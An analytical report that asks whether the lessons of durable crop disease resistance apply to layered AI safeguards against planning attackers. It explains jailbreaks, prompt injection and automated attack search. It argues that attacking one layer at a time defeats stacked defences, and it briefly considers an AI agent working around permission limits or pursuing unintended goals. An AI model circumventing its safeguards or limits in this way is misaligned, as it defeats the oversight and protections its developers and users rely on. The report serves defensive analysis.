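# Do the lessons of durable crop resistance hold for AI safeguards against intelligent attackers?

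## Crop resistance and AI safeguards: what is being compared

Plant breeders protect crops from disease by breeding resistance into them. AI developers use safeguards to stop their systems from giving dangerous help or taking forbidden actions. Both often combine several defences. A wheat breeder can put three genes for resistance to yellow rust, a fungal disease, into one variety, so that a strain of rust has to overcome all three to infect the plant. An AI company can train its chatbot to refuse requests for help with a weapon and run separate filters on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Someone who wants that help then has to get past all three defences.

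Some crop varieties have stayed resistant for decades. A common explanation is that a fungus changes by blind mutation, which rarely produces several particular changes in the same spore. A person attacking a chatbot, however, can plan, learn from a refusal, and leave a program running that tries one variant after another. So it matters whether stacked defences work in crops because the fungus has no foresight, or for some other reason that would still hold against an opponent who thinks.

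### How a fungus gets past a resistant crop

Much crop resistance depends on the plant detecting a pathogen, which is a disease-causing fungus, bacterium or virus. A receptor in the plant cell detects a molecule that the pathogen makes, and the plant stops the infection, often by killing the infected cell. A single plant gene with a large effect on resistance is called a major resistance gene, and these genes usually work through detection. If a mutation alters the molecule or stops the pathogen from making it, the receptor no longer detects the pathogen. Plant pathologists call the resulting ability to infect a plant that carries the gene "virulence", a narrower meaning than the everyday one.

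Such mutations are rare, but pathogen populations are enormous. McDonald and Linde (2002), in *Pathogen Population Genetics, Evolutionary Potential, and Durable Resistance*, calculate that at a mutation rate of one in 100,000, a population of a million contains about 10 mutants, and a population of 100 million about 1,000. A few mutants do little harm by themselves, but selection turns them into an epidemic where every plant in a region carries the same resistance gene, because the mutants can multiply there and other strains can't. Recombination, the reshuffling of genes when pathogens mate, can bring together in one strain virulence mutations that arose in different strains. Wind carries the spores of rusts and powdery mildews over long distances, and trade and travel carry many pathogens further than they would get on their own. McDonald and Linde rate pathogens that both mate and clone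 themselves as the most dangerous, because mating produces new combinations of genes and cloning then copies the ones that work.

Relying on one major gene usually leads to a cycle of boom and bust. The gene works so well that farmers plant it over a wide area, and the wide planting favours any strain that can overcome it. In a recent case, UC Davis' *First Large‐Scale Breakdown of Yr15 Resistance to Wheat Yellow Rust* reports that the wheat gene Yr15 gave effective protection against yellow rust for over three decades, and links its failure to the strong selection that came with its wide use. In late winter and early spring of 2025, severe rust appeared on British varieties that growers had considered highly resistant, first in Northumberland and Tyne and Wear. Rothamsted Research's *Rapid response launched to tackle new yellow rust strains threatening UK wheat* reported that more than half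 of the UK's wheat area was potentially vulnerable, including the three most widely grown varieties. That May, Niab, which runs the national survey of cereal diseases, still could not tell whether the new strain had evolved in Britain or arrived from abroad.

One alternative to a single major gene is quantitative resistance, which is partial and usually comes from several genes of smaller effect. It generally slows the pathogen's growth or spread without stopping it, though *Quantitative Resistance to Plant Pathogens in Pyramiding Strategies for Durable Crop Protection* (2017) notes that a few strong genes of this type can sometimes add up to complete resistance. McDonald and Linde built a small model to show how partial resistance fails. The plant has five genes that each hold the disease back a little. The pathogen has five genes that can counteract them, in two copies each, and every counteracting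 copy lets the disease cover another 5 per cent of the leaf. Coverage therefore ranges from zero for a strain with no such copies, which cannot infect the plant, to half the leaf for a strain with all ten. Selection raises the average over the years, but growers would struggle to notice because strains differ so much and the weather has such a large effect. McDonald and Linde call this process erosion, in contrast to the sudden breakdown of a major gene.

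A pyramid combines two or more resistance genes in the same plant. Breeders hope that the pathogen will not acquire all the mutations needed to overcome them, but this mechanism is uncertain. Mundt (2014), in *Durable resistance*, wrote that the mechanisms by which pyramids contribute to durability "remain elusive".

In plant pathology, durable resistance means resistance that stays effective while farmers widely grow a variety that carries it. Lasting for many years is weak evidence of durability if only a few farms grew plants with the resistance gene. Durable resistance also need not be permanent. McDonald points out in *Using dynamic diversity to achieve durable disease resistance in agricultural ecosystems* that most resistant varieties eventually fail.

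A wheat variety's genes don't change during the season, so any durability in its resistance must come from making adaptation hard for the pathogen. *Defensive complexity and the phylogenetic conservation of immune control* (Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom, 2012) draws a related distinction for immune systems. According to the paper, most biologists who write about hosts and pathogens study races in which rapid evolution wins, but a host can also win by deterring rapid change in its opponent. AI developers are mostly in a race with attackers. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares current safety training to the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders in computer security, with developers patching attacks as they turn up. Durable crop resistance is attractive by comparison because it seems to offer a defence that holds without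 constant repair.

### What AI safeguards do, and what counts as a break

The most familiar safeguard is trained refusal. After building a language model, a developer fine-tunes it, training it further on examples of the desired behaviour until it declines certain requests. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads the user's message or the chatbot's reply and blocks whatever it scores as dangerous. Developers also set permission limits on AI agents, which are systems that browse the web, run code or send messages. These limits prevent an agent from opening certain files or making payments, whatever the model outputs. Safeguards are layered when an attack has to get past all of them. Security engineers call this defence in depth, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) states that this approach assumes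 the components fail under different conditions.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks work once, for one question, but a universal jailbreak works across many requests, which makes it far more serious. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that the AI system will read, and the system follows them against the interests of the person it is working for.

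Plant pathologists define a break in resistance more strictly than most discussions of jailbreaks define a break in a safeguard. *Major winter wheat yellow rust resistance gene fails*, from AHDB, the British farm body that runs trials of recommended varieties, describes how the suspected failure of the Yr15 gene was confirmed. Trial operators sent diseased leaves to the survey laboratory, which put the rust on a test variety known to carry Yr15. The rust infected the plants and produced spores profusely. Separate work with molecular markers confirmed that several affected varieties contained the gene, so its absence could not explain their infection. Niab later reported that about three quarters of the samples it tested in detail could overcome Yr15. The equivalent for AI would be an attack that works repeatedly against a named safeguard, with proof that the safeguard was switched on. Some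 of the testing needed to show this already takes place. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says the institute tests leading systems for weak safeguards both before and after release.

A deeper difference is how much harm a single failure can do. A virulent spore that leaves no offspring does a farmer almost no harm, but one complete answer to a question about a weapon may be all that an attacker wanted. This makes partial resistance harder to value in AI than in wheat. If a filter stops nine attempts in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries, and more than a 99 per cent chance in fifty. A wheat variety that cut infections by nine tenths would be very good, but the filter is similarly valuable only if attempts take a lot of money or effort, or if the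 developer notices the failed ones and acts on them.

### Three kinds of attacker

The word "attacker" covers opponents who differ a great deal, and an argument about one of them may fail for another.

A person working alone makes few attempts but can choose them well. In *Challenges in cybersecurity*, Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues (2021) compare vertebrate immune systems with computer security. They note that natural selection moves in small steps, limited by mutation and recombination rates, whereas human designers can in principle make sweeping changes in one step. They were writing about people who design defences, but people who design attacks have the same freedom. They also caution that what designers actually do often stays tied to what came before, and this applies to attackers too.

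Automated attack search uses a program, often built on a language model, to propose attacks, score the results and improve the attacks. Some of these programs explicitly imitate evolution, and defenders can use them too. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a system, CEMMA, that mutates and crosses jailbreaks, then uses the successful ones to update the defence. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs an evolving attacker with a guard model that trains against it. Of all the opponents a safeguard faces, automated search looks most like a rust population, because it varies its attacks, tests them and multiplies those that succeed. The resemblance is weaker when a language model writes the variants, because it can draw on what people already know about jailbreaks instead of changing them at random.

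The remaining case is an AI system pursuing a goal of its own. It could be an agent that works around a permission limit because the limit stands between it and a finished task, or, more speculatively, a system whose training gave it aims that nobody intended. The AI Security Institute's factsheet lists unintended autonomous behaviour and possible loss of control among the risks on which the British government funds research. Here the layers themselves change. Trained refusal is no longer a barrier in front of the attacker; it is part of the attacker's own training, and if that training went wrong the refusal may be missing as well. Permission limits and outside monitoring have to carry most of the weight. (Prompt injection does not belong here. The attacker in that case is the person who wrote the hidden instructions, and the AI system is the tool.)

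### Where the parts match

The comparison depends on several pairings. Some of them are poor.

| In crops | For AI safeguards | How well the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | An attempt: a new prompt or plan | Badly for an attacker who plans. Mutations arise without regard to what the pathogen needs; people choose their attempts. Better for search programs that vary attacks at random. |
| Recombination | Combining tricks that worked separately | Well, though attackers can do it on purpose. |
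| Selection | Feedback: a refusal, a score, a partial answer | Partly. A spore either leaves offspring or does not. An attacker can sometimes tell which layer stopped the attempt. |
| Fitness cost: the growth or spread a pathogen loses through the change that overcomes resistance | The attacker's cost: time, money, closed accounts, a poorer answer | Badly. A virulent strain carries its cost from generation to generation. An attacker may pay once and reuse the result. |
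| Spread of spores | Sharing a working attack | Partly. Copying a text takes seconds. |
| A field of one variety | Deployment: many copies of one model | Well for uniformity, badly for repair. A developer can update a hosted model everywhere; a farmer cannot swap the genes of a standing crop. |

Where the comparison with crops fails, planning and easy copying favour the attacker, while quick repair favours the developer. Differences in motive affect both sides. A pathogen that kills its host too fast may fail to spread, which limits the damage in many diseases. Schrom and colleagues observe that people who attack computers mostly want something other than reproduction, such as money, data or mischief, so the same limit need not apply.

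AI researchers have taken up the comparison with crop uniformity most readily. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that because so few organisations can afford to build leading models, many AI agents will probably run on a small number of similar ones and share their security weaknesses. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) go further. They start from the protection that genetic diversity gives natural populations and ask how many different attacks it takes to compromise a given share of a group of models. If one or two are enough, the models are effectively a monoculture for an attacker, however many companies made them.

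### When a lesson carries over

No published work appears to compare the durability of crop resistance directly with that of AI safeguards. Schrom and colleagues come closest, but they write about immunity and ordinary computer security. *Position: Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World* (2026) takes biological immunity as its model for AI safety and does not discuss crops. In The Conversation's *Pathogens attack plants like hackers* (2018), a plant disease researcher at Virginia Tech used hacking to explain plant disease, describing the search for plant genes that a pathogen depends on as closing exploitable loopholes. This report therefore assembles the positions in the dispute from people who wrote separately about crops, security and AI, so a plant pathologist's doubts about gene pyramids, for example, are not claims about AI safeguards.

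Computer security experts have already had a long dispute over a lesson from farming, and it shows how such comparisons can go wrong. In 2003 a group that included Bruce Schneier warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a software monoculture, as vulnerable to a single attack as Ireland's one variety of potato had been to blight. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) called the reasoning "rubbish" and complained that analogies let people avoid thinking about the subject at hand. Schneier later conceded much of this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He noted that computers running the same software still sit behind different firewalls with different settings, and that the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity is also expensive, since each extra system needs its own experts. His most damaging objection is that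 two operating systems provide far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties grown in South America, and that a mixed network can be less safe than a uniform one because an intruder may need to breach only its weakest part.

That history suggests a test: a lesson transfers only if the mechanism that made it true in crops is also present for safeguards. The lesson that a flaw in one copy is a flaw in every copy holds for hosted AI models, at least until the developer issues a fix. The lesson to mix varieties holds only where breaking one component leaves the others working and the attacker still has to deal with them. A difference between a fungus and a human attacker defeats a lesson only if it removes the mechanism behind it. For example, if gene pyramids last because joint mutations are rare, foresight could remove most of their advantage. If they last because virulence reduces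 the pathogen's fitness, foresight matters less and what the attacker must spend or give up matters more.

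## Why crop resistance lasts: rare mutations and the rival explanations

The usual explanation for why a pyramid lasts is based on the arithmetic of mutation. Plant pathologists have argued since at least 1990 over how much of the durability this explains, and there are several other explanations.

### The product rule

Suppose rust needs one separate change to get past each resistance gene in a plant, and a new spore carries any particular one of those changes with probability u. If the changes arise independently, a spore gains two particular changes at once with probability u × u, and k of them with probability uᵏ. The expected number of spores, out of N new ones, that can infect a plant with a pyramid of k genes is therefore N × uᵏ.

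At McDonald and Linde's mutation rate of one in 100,000, a population of 100 million spores has about 1,000 mutants able to overcome one resistance gene. Each gene that a breeder adds divides the expected number by 100,000, so the same population has, on average, only 0.01 mutants able to overcome two genes. It would take a hundred such populations, on average, to produce one of these mutants, and ten million to produce one able to overcome three genes.

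Mundt's *Probability of Mutation to Multiple Virulence and Durability of Resistance Gene Pyramids* (1990) quotes two of the more confident forecasts based on this reasoning. Wheeler and Diachun suggested that a variety with four or five resistance genes might stay resistant for centuries. In *Estimated Relation Between Numbers of Urediniospores* (1985), Schafer and Roelfs calculated that stem rust would need four times the wheat area of the United States to produce a single mutant able to infect a wheat with six resistance genes. Such figures are very sensitive to the mutation rate, u. If the true rate is ten times the assumed one, the expected number of six-gene mutants is a million times higher. Mundt also notes that some virulence mutations turn up in the field far more often than others.

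The rule also assumes that the pathogen has to make all the changes at once. If farmers nearby grow a variety with only one of the pyramid's two genes, a strain that overcomes that gene can multiply in their fields. Once it has produced 100 million spores, about 1,000 of them will also carry the other change. The pyramid is then no harder to overcome than a single gene. Two strains that each have one of the changes can also mate and produce offspring with both.

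### Does the number of genes predict durability?

Mundt wrote his letter because lecturers often taught the product rule as the reason pyramids last. Under this explanation, which he called the "probabilities hypothesis", a variety with several major genes is durable because the pathogen is unlikely to mutate independently at every matching gene. The chance that it will is the product of the separate mutation rates. Mundt agreed that pyramids had often lasted, but he doubted that this was the reason. If the hypothesis were right, the number of genes should predict durability strongly, because each extra gene would make the full set of mutations much less likely.

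His main evidence came from records of stem rust on spring wheats in western Canada. Seven of the varieties that Canada licensed between 1951 and 1978 had known resistance genes, and five of those were still resistant in 1978. The two that failed were Canthatch, with five known genes, and Pitic 62, with two. Five older varieties each had four resistance genes. Rust overcame three of these varieties, and the other two were already susceptible when farmers first got them.

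Durability matched the presence of one gene, Sr6, more closely than it matched the number of genes. Four of the five surviving varieties carried Sr6, and neither of the two that failed did. Sr6 alone can't have protected the survivors, since rust able to overcome it was common in North America. Mundt thought it more likely that overcoming Sr6 together with certain other genes makes rust grow or spread poorly.

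The variety Selkirk is his best case. It covered up to 85 per cent of Manitoba's wheat area between 1955 and 1965 and had six known resistance genes. Four of them had already been used in two older varieties, Renown and Redman, and rust that could infect those varieties was present when Selkirk came out in 1953. The rust therefore had only two new genes to overcome, so under the product rule Selkirk should have had much less protection than a count of six suggests. Rust strains able to overcome all six genes later appeared in North America, but they were not fit enough to stay common, and Selkirk remained resistant. The product rule can explain why such a strain fails to arise, but not why the crop stays healthy after one has arisen.

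Seven varieties is a small sample, and Mundt called the evidence inconclusive at best. Field experience rarely shows which explanation is right, because the crop looks equally healthy whether the virulent mutant never arose or arose and died out.

### Do the changes arise independently?

The other weak point is the assumption that virulence mutations are independent. Mundt reviewed several experiments in which researchers damaged the genes of rust fungi and looked for new virulence. In one, Statler treated leaf rust with a chemical mutagen and obtained 15 mutant cultures. If virulence mutations were rare and independent, nearly all of the cultures should have gained just one. Only two cultures did, while the other 13 gained between two and six.

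Griffiths and Carr got an even stranger result with ultraviolet light and a rust that attacks oats. Among only about 150 living spores, they found a mutant that could infect six oat varieties its parent could not, though it had lost the ability to infect a seventh. The mutant's pattern of virulence matched that of strains from fields in Argentina and Israel, which suggests that such jumps also happen outside the laboratory.

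This could plausibly happen in several ways. A fungus often gains virulence when one of its genes stops working, so if several such genes lie side by side, losing that stretch of chromosome can give it several virulences at once. Flax rust has a gene that switches off five of the genes by which flax plants detect it, and a single mutation there could defeat five resistance genes. Gates and Loegering (1991), in *Mutation to Wider Virulence in Puccinia graminis f. sp. tritici*, obtained stem rust mutants that overcame several wheat genes at once, and proposed that the fungus has one or more general genes for doing so. Moury, Michon and colleagues (2023), in *A Single Nonsynonymous Substitution in the RNA-Dependent RNA Polymerase*, describe one small change to a potato virus Y protein that defeats two different forms of resistance in peppers. For a pyramid of those two resistances, the chance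 of failure per new virus would be u, and the product rule's estimate of u² would be too low by a factor of many thousands.

A deletion that removes several genes at once would make multiple virulence easier to acquire. Mundt thought such a deletion would probably also damage the fungus in other ways, making multiple virulence harder to combine with vigorous growth.

### The reply from the rust laboratories

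The following year, the rust specialists Kolmer, Dyck and Roelfs defended pyramiding as a breeding strategy in *An Appraisal of Stem and Leaf Rust Resistance* and disputed Mundt's reading of the Canadian records. Mundt set out their main points in his reply, a second letter published in 1991 under his original title with the words *Further Comments* added.

Their best example came from leaf rust. The varieties Manitou and Neepawa had a single resistance gene, Lr13, and were susceptible by 1974. Three varieties with two genes had stayed highly resistant: Chris since 1966 and Era since 1972, both with Lr13 and Lr34, and Columbus since 1980, with Lr13 and Lr16. Kolmer and colleagues took the longer-lasting resistance of the two-gene varieties as support for the probabilities hypothesis.

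Mundt pointed out that varieties with Lr13 alone occupied 77 per cent of the prairies' hard red spring wheat area in 1975 and 69 per cent in 1987, so there must have been plenty of rust that could already overcome Lr13. That rust needed only one more mutation to infect Chris, Era or Columbus. If the rarity of joint mutations were all that protected these varieties, they should have been about as vulnerable as a variety with a single gene that rust had not yet overcome. Their resistance lasted, so something else was protecting them. The strength of Lr16 alone can't explain this, because Selkirk had Lr16 and another leaf rust gene, and its leaf rust resistance failed.

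Kolmer and colleagues also noted that two of Mundt's susceptible varieties, Thatcher and Renown, had been moderately resistant in test plots since 1963. Mundt attributed this to farmers having stopped growing them. Thatcher fell from 62 per cent of Manitoba's wheat area in 1941 to under 2 per cent in 1961, after which hardly any rust adapted to it was left to blow into the plots. Resistance that returns after farmers abandon a variety isn't durable in the plant pathologist's sense.

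A stronger objection is that the mutation experiments used chemicals and X-rays, which cause far more damage than ordinary reproduction does. Mundt replied that the overall rate matters less than how often multiple changes occur relative to single ones, but he admitted that nobody could be sure this ratio is the same in the field. The field evidence is mixed. Kolmer and colleagues cited work by Green in which one group of stem rust strains had evolved by a series of single changes. Mundt replied that Green had looked for the same pattern in two other groups and hadn't found it. He added that a strain that appeared in 1950 could attack every resistant variety in Canada but one, though he acknowledged that many mechanisms might have produced it. One would expect to see single changes anyway when breeders release genes one at a time.

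Mundt has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether joint mutation is the main reason these wheats lasted. Selkirk and the leaf rust varieties are hard to explain if Mundt is wrong. But neither side could measure how much protection the rarity of joint mutations added, and Mundt wrote that it would be very difficult even to breed the plants needed for a proper test.

### Other ways a pyramid could last

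Mundt's second letter lists four mechanisms by which combining genes might make resistance last, and several could operate at once. One is the low probability of joint mutation. Another is that particular combinations of virulence reduce the pathogen's fitness, as he suspected for Sr6 and its partners. A third, more general mechanism is that a strain with several changes is unlikely to be vigorous, whichever changes they are, and may need a long period of further selection to recover.

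The remaining mechanism is luck. Some resistance genes, or small groups of them, are more durable than others, and a breeder who combines many is more likely to include a durable one. If one gene in ten were exceptionally durable, a variety with six resistance genes chosen at random would have a 47 per cent chance of carrying at least one. Pyramids would then last longer on average even if the other genes contributed nothing.

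Recent work fits this explanation better than one based only on the number of genes. In *Resistance Gene Pyramiding in Wheat (Triticum aestivum L.)*, Kwiatek, Bobrowska and colleagues (2026) still base the strategy on the low chance that a pathogen will overcome all the genes at once. But they report that most combinations of leaf rust resistance genes limit disease about as well as the best single gene in the combination, though a few genes strengthen their partners. These results concern the strength of resistance, which may not match how long it lasts. They also describe five stem rust resistance genes that researchers inserted into wheat as a single block. The wheat was highly resistant in field trials, but the researchers could confirm the function of only four genes and later identified a rust isolate that could overcome several of them. Only years of wide cultivation can show whether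 the block is durable.

### Arising is quicker than establishing

The Selkirk case suggests asking separately how long a virulent strain takes to arise and how long it then takes to become established. In *Measures of durability of resistance*, van den Bosch and Gilligan (2003) questioned the usual practice of measuring durability as the time until virulence reaches a set frequency. They compared this measure with others, including the expected time until a virulent strain arrives, by mutation or from elsewhere, and establishes a population.

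Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues (2018), in *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding*, timed the stages separately in a computer simulation of cereal rust. The simulated landscape was four square kilometres of about 150 fields, some planted with a susceptible variety and the rest with resistant ones. They ran the simulation 180,000 times with different planting schemes, mutation rates and fitness costs, each time for 48 growing seasons of 120 days. In the runs with a pyramid, the resistant plants carried two major genes, each of which gave complete protection until the rust overcame it.

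The model's settings allow a rough check of the product rule. The landscape has room for about eight million infection sites, and each infectious site releases about three spores a day, so the whole landscape could produce at most 25 million spores a day. Rimbaud and colleagues used two mutation rates. At one in 10,000, the chance that a single spore has both mutations is one in 100 million, so a fully infected landscape would produce such a spore about every four days. At one in ten million, it would take about four million days, or more than 30,000 seasons.

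At the lower mutation rate, the simulation behaved as the rule predicts. Strains able to overcome one gene appeared within a year, but none able to overcome both ever appeared, so the pyramid held in every run. At the higher rate, these double mutants appeared after about half a year on average, but they took an average of 14 years to infect their first resistant plant and at least 24 to become established. The true average time to establishment is longer because Rimbaud and colleagues recorded any pyramid that outlasted the simulation as lasting 48 years, and about 30 per cent did at the higher rate.

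Two things held the double mutants back. Only about one infected site in 10,000 survives each harvest to start the next season's epidemic, so a strain with few infections usually dies out then. The mutants also arise among susceptible plants, where their new abilities don't help them and may reduce their fitness, and they have to compete with ordinary rust until some spores happen to blow into a resistant field.

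At the higher mutation rate, whether and when the double mutant became established depended more on how much virulence reduced infection of susceptible plants than on any other setting. The double mutant became established in almost every run when there was no reduction, and in 49 per cent of the runs with pyramids when the reduction was three quarters.

A companion paper, *Assessing the durability and efficiency of landscape-based strategies to deploy plant resistance* (Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues, 2018), shows how much the outcome varies by chance. Its simulations used the higher mutation rate, a fixed fitness penalty of one half for each virulence, and resistant plants in 80 per cent of the fields. A single gene failed in under a year. With a second gene added, rust became established after 20.7 years on average, but the middle 90 per cent of runs ranged from under one year to the full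 50 years simulated.

Rimbaud and colleagues chose their mutation rates to contrast the strategies, so these figures are not forecasts for real wheat. They also point out that their assumptions favour pyramids, because no rust in the model starts with any of the needed mutations, the mutations arise independently, and the rust never mates. Breeders often build pyramids by adding a new gene to ones that farmers already grow elsewhere, so some of the needed mutations may be circulating from the start.

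### What protects a resistance gene in peppers

Experiments with peppers and potato virus Y have done more to separate the explanations in living plants. The major resistance gene pvr2 protects peppers from the virus, but it fails much more often in some pepper lines than in others, so the plant's other genes (its genetic background) must affect how long its resistance lasts.

Quenouille and colleagues, in *Farther, slower, stronger*, tested three ways a plant's genetic background might help a major resistance gene last. The background might add quantitative resistance so that the virus multiplies less, increase the number of mutations the virus needs to overcome the gene, or slow the selection of mutants that have already arisen. The experiments supported all three, and the added quantitative resistance explained a large part of the differences in how often the major gene failed.

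The result supports the rarity argument more strongly than the Canadian wheats do. In the product rule, a plant in which the virus multiplies less has a smaller N, and a plant that the virus needs extra mutations to overcome has a larger k. The rule doesn't cover slower selection, because selection acts on mutants that already exist. So rarity and slow selection both help in this case, but these plants combine a major gene with partial resistance to a virus. A pyramid of major genes against a fungus may work differently.

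*Role of the Genetic Background in Resistance to Plant Viruses* reports that, in the same plants, every region of the pepper genome that affected how much virus built up also affected how often pvr2 failed. Unexpectedly, the version of a gene that did most to prevent failure came from the susceptible parent of the cross. A breeder who moves a resistance gene into a new variety could therefore unintentionally lengthen or shorten the gene's useful life.

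*Estimating virus effective population size and selection without neutral markers* compared 15 pepper lines that all had the same major resistance gene. The lines differed widely in how strongly they selected among five variants of the virus, and in how much chance affected which variants survived. Chance matters most when few viruses survive to continue an infection, because even the best-adapted variant can then disappear. The plants' other genes could slow the virus's adaptation, but the researchers found no line in which the best-adapted variants were at a disadvantage.

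### Why partial resistance needs a different explanation

The rarity argument works best when partial adaptation gives the pathogen no advantage, as with a pyramid of major genes. A strain that overcomes one of two genes still can't infect the plant, so selection in that field doesn't favour it, and it can't build up there before acquiring the other mutation. By contrast, quantitative resistance allows some infection from the start, and a small change in the pathogen can allow a little more.

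The settings that Rimbaud and colleagues used in their companion paper show the difference in numbers. Overcoming a major gene there halves a strain's ability to infect plants without that gene. Quantitative resistance halves the infection rate at first, and the pathogen can recover the loss in five steps, paying for each gain with an equal loss on susceptible plants. If the five steps are the same size, infection rates look like this, with 1 standing for ordinary rust on a susceptible plant:

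| Changes the strain has made | Two-gene pyramid | Susceptible plant, after changes against the pyramid | Quantitative resistance | Susceptible plant, after changes against quantitative resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | – | – | 1 | 0.5 |

Against the pyramid, the first change leaves the strain worse off, because it still can't infect resistant plants and has lost half its ability to infect susceptible ones. Against quantitative resistance, the first change brings a fifth more infections on resistant plants and a tenth fewer on susceptible ones. A strain with that change can become common, and a second change can then arise among its many descendants. The pathogen acquires the changes one after another, so the tiny probability of acquiring all of them at once, uᵏ, doesn't apply.

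If quantitative resistance is durable, there must be another reason, and the two candidates are weak selection and fitness costs. According to the American Phytopathological Society's teaching material, mutation alone would change pathogen populations too slowly for anyone to notice. Selection speeds up the change, but much less when a mutant has a small advantage than when it can feed on a crop that no other strain can infect. Fitness costs could also limit adaptation. In the table, each step gains the pathogen 0.1 on resistant plants and loses it 0.1 on susceptible ones. As a crude average, a step therefore benefits the pathogen only where more than half the plants are resistant, so the pathogen may take only some of the steps, or none.

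The field record broadly supports this. Cowger and Brown's review, *Durability of Quantitative Resistance in Crops*, finds that quantitative resistance has usually lasted much longer than major-gene resistance. Some of it has eroded, though generally more slowly, especially where farmers grow the resistant varieties widely and epidemics are regular. The review also cites experimental evidence that adapting to quantitative resistance has a fitness cost for pathogens, but little is known about the molecular mechanisms of this adaptation.

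Cowger and Brown also argue that the published record probably makes quantitative resistance look less durable than it is, because researchers are more likely to report that a variety is losing its resistance than that it held up for another year. They suggest checking the published record against several years of disease ratings from variety trials, which cover both the varieties that held up and those that didn't.

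How long resistance lasts varies widely. *The replicative fitness and virulence of potato virus Y evolve differently* (2026) reports that potato virus Y adapted completely to quantitative resistance in peppers within a few months in the laboratory, while lettuce mosaic virus took 20 years to do the same in commercial lettuce. The paper also discusses tolerance, where a plant suffers less from an infection without reducing the amount of virus in it. In theory, tolerance should hardly select for new strains, since it doesn't hinder the virus. Yet the tolerance of some commercial courgettes weakened after the virus that infects them evolved. A mutation that undermines a plant's defence can spread because it helps the virus in another way, such as in moving between plants.

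### How the explanations would fare against another attacker

Foresight weakens the rarity explanation most, especially if attackers can tell when they have defeated one layer and so can work on the layers one at a time (staged search). Where one trick defeats several layers, the odds of defeating each layer can't simply be multiplied together for any attacker, with or without foresight, as happened with Statler's leaf rust.

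The fitness-cost explanation applies better to intelligent attackers, unless they can plan a way through that carries a smaller penalty. Mundt's explanation, that a breeder who combines several genes may by luck include a strong one, would also apply. Adding layers of safeguards makes it more likely that one of them is strong, provided that what makes it strong against ordinary attempts also works against planned ones.

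The slow establishment in the simulations is much less reassuring. Most of the 24 years passed after a suitable strain had appeared, because it still had to survive winters and drift to resistant fields. An attacker who needs only one success and can choose where to aim it doesn't face that delay, so the relevant figure is the half year it took the first double mutant to appear.

In peppers, much of the protection came from keeping the virus population small. Limiting the number of attempts should similarly help against an automated search that relies on volume, but much less against a person who makes a few good guesses. Weak selection is also a poor defence against someone who plans. A slightly better strain of rust needs many generations to become common and may vanish by chance first, whereas a person who finds a slightly better attack can write it down and build on it the next day.

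## The case that a planning attacker removes the advantage

The case against relying on layers starts from the fact that a person can save partial progress. Someone who finds a way past one of two filters can keep it while looking for a way past the other, but a rust fungus that overcomes only one of a crop's two resistance genes gains nothing from it in that field. An attacker who plans can also pick the weakest point of a defence and learn from what the defender does. These arguments come from cybernetics, the study of problem solving and research on terrorism, and most are much older than chatbots.

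### All at once, or one layer at a time

Suppose a chatbot has k layers of safeguards, and a fresh attempt has the same small chance, p, of getting past any one of them. If nothing carries over between attempts, the attacker succeeds only when a single attempt passes every layer. By the product rule, the chance of that is pᵏ.

An attacker who succeeds with probability q on each attempt needs 1/q attempts on average. If E is this average, the attacker makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − q, fails and still needs E more on average. So E = 1 + (1 − q)E, which gives E = 1/q. The chance of getting past all k layers at once is pᵏ, so an attacker needs 1/pᵏ attempts on average to do it.

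Now suppose the attacker keeps what works. They try things until something passes one layer, which takes 1/p attempts on average. They reuse that solution in every later attempt while they look for something that passes the next layer, which takes another 1/p. After k searches they have passed all k layers, in about k/p attempts.

With three layers and a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past each, the first method takes a billion attempts and the second takes 3,000. At one attempt a second, the first would take nearly 32 years and the second 50 minutes. A fourth layer would multiply the first number of attempts by a thousand but add only a thousand to the second.

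This comparison goes back at least to Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952). Ashby wanted to know how a brain with an enormous number of parts could settle into a working arrangement. He imagined someone watching the last digit on the number plates of passing cars, hoping to see 0 through 9 in order. If the ten digits have to come on ten consecutive cars, the wait is about ten billion cars. If the watcher can wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, the wait is about a hundred cars, because each digit takes ten on average (Ashby put the total at fifty). He also considered parts that settle independently and at the same time, which is faster still. An attacker who could test three layers separately and simultaneously would need about 1,800 rounds at the same odds.

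Ashby's other example was a crystal growing in a solution. It could never form if billions of molecules had to fall into place at the same instant, but it grows easily because each molecule can join the ones already there. Keeping partial successes saves time, and even a process without foresight, like crystal growth, can do this when the partial successes last.

### What foresight adds

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and whose customers often interrupt them by phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds his from stable units of about ten parts, so he loses only a little work. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon concluded that the time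 a complex biological form takes to evolve depends heavily on whether there are stable intermediate forms.

Rust attacking a crop with a pyramid of resistance genes has to overcome all of them before it can infect the plant, so overcoming only some gives it no advantage there. This resembles the position of Tempus, the watchmaker in Herbert Simon's parable who has to start a watch again whenever he is interrupted. The exception is when a nearby field grows a variety with just one of the genes. A strain that has overcome that gene can multiply there until another genetic change arises.

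For an attacker, a stable form can be a written record of partial progress. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone turning the dials blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries on average, but if a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, about 500 are enough. With nine dials correct, the door is still locked, but the burglar keeps those settings because they know the tenth will open it. Natural selection keeps a change only if the organism carrying it survives and reproduces, whereas a planner can keep a step that has no benefit until the end.

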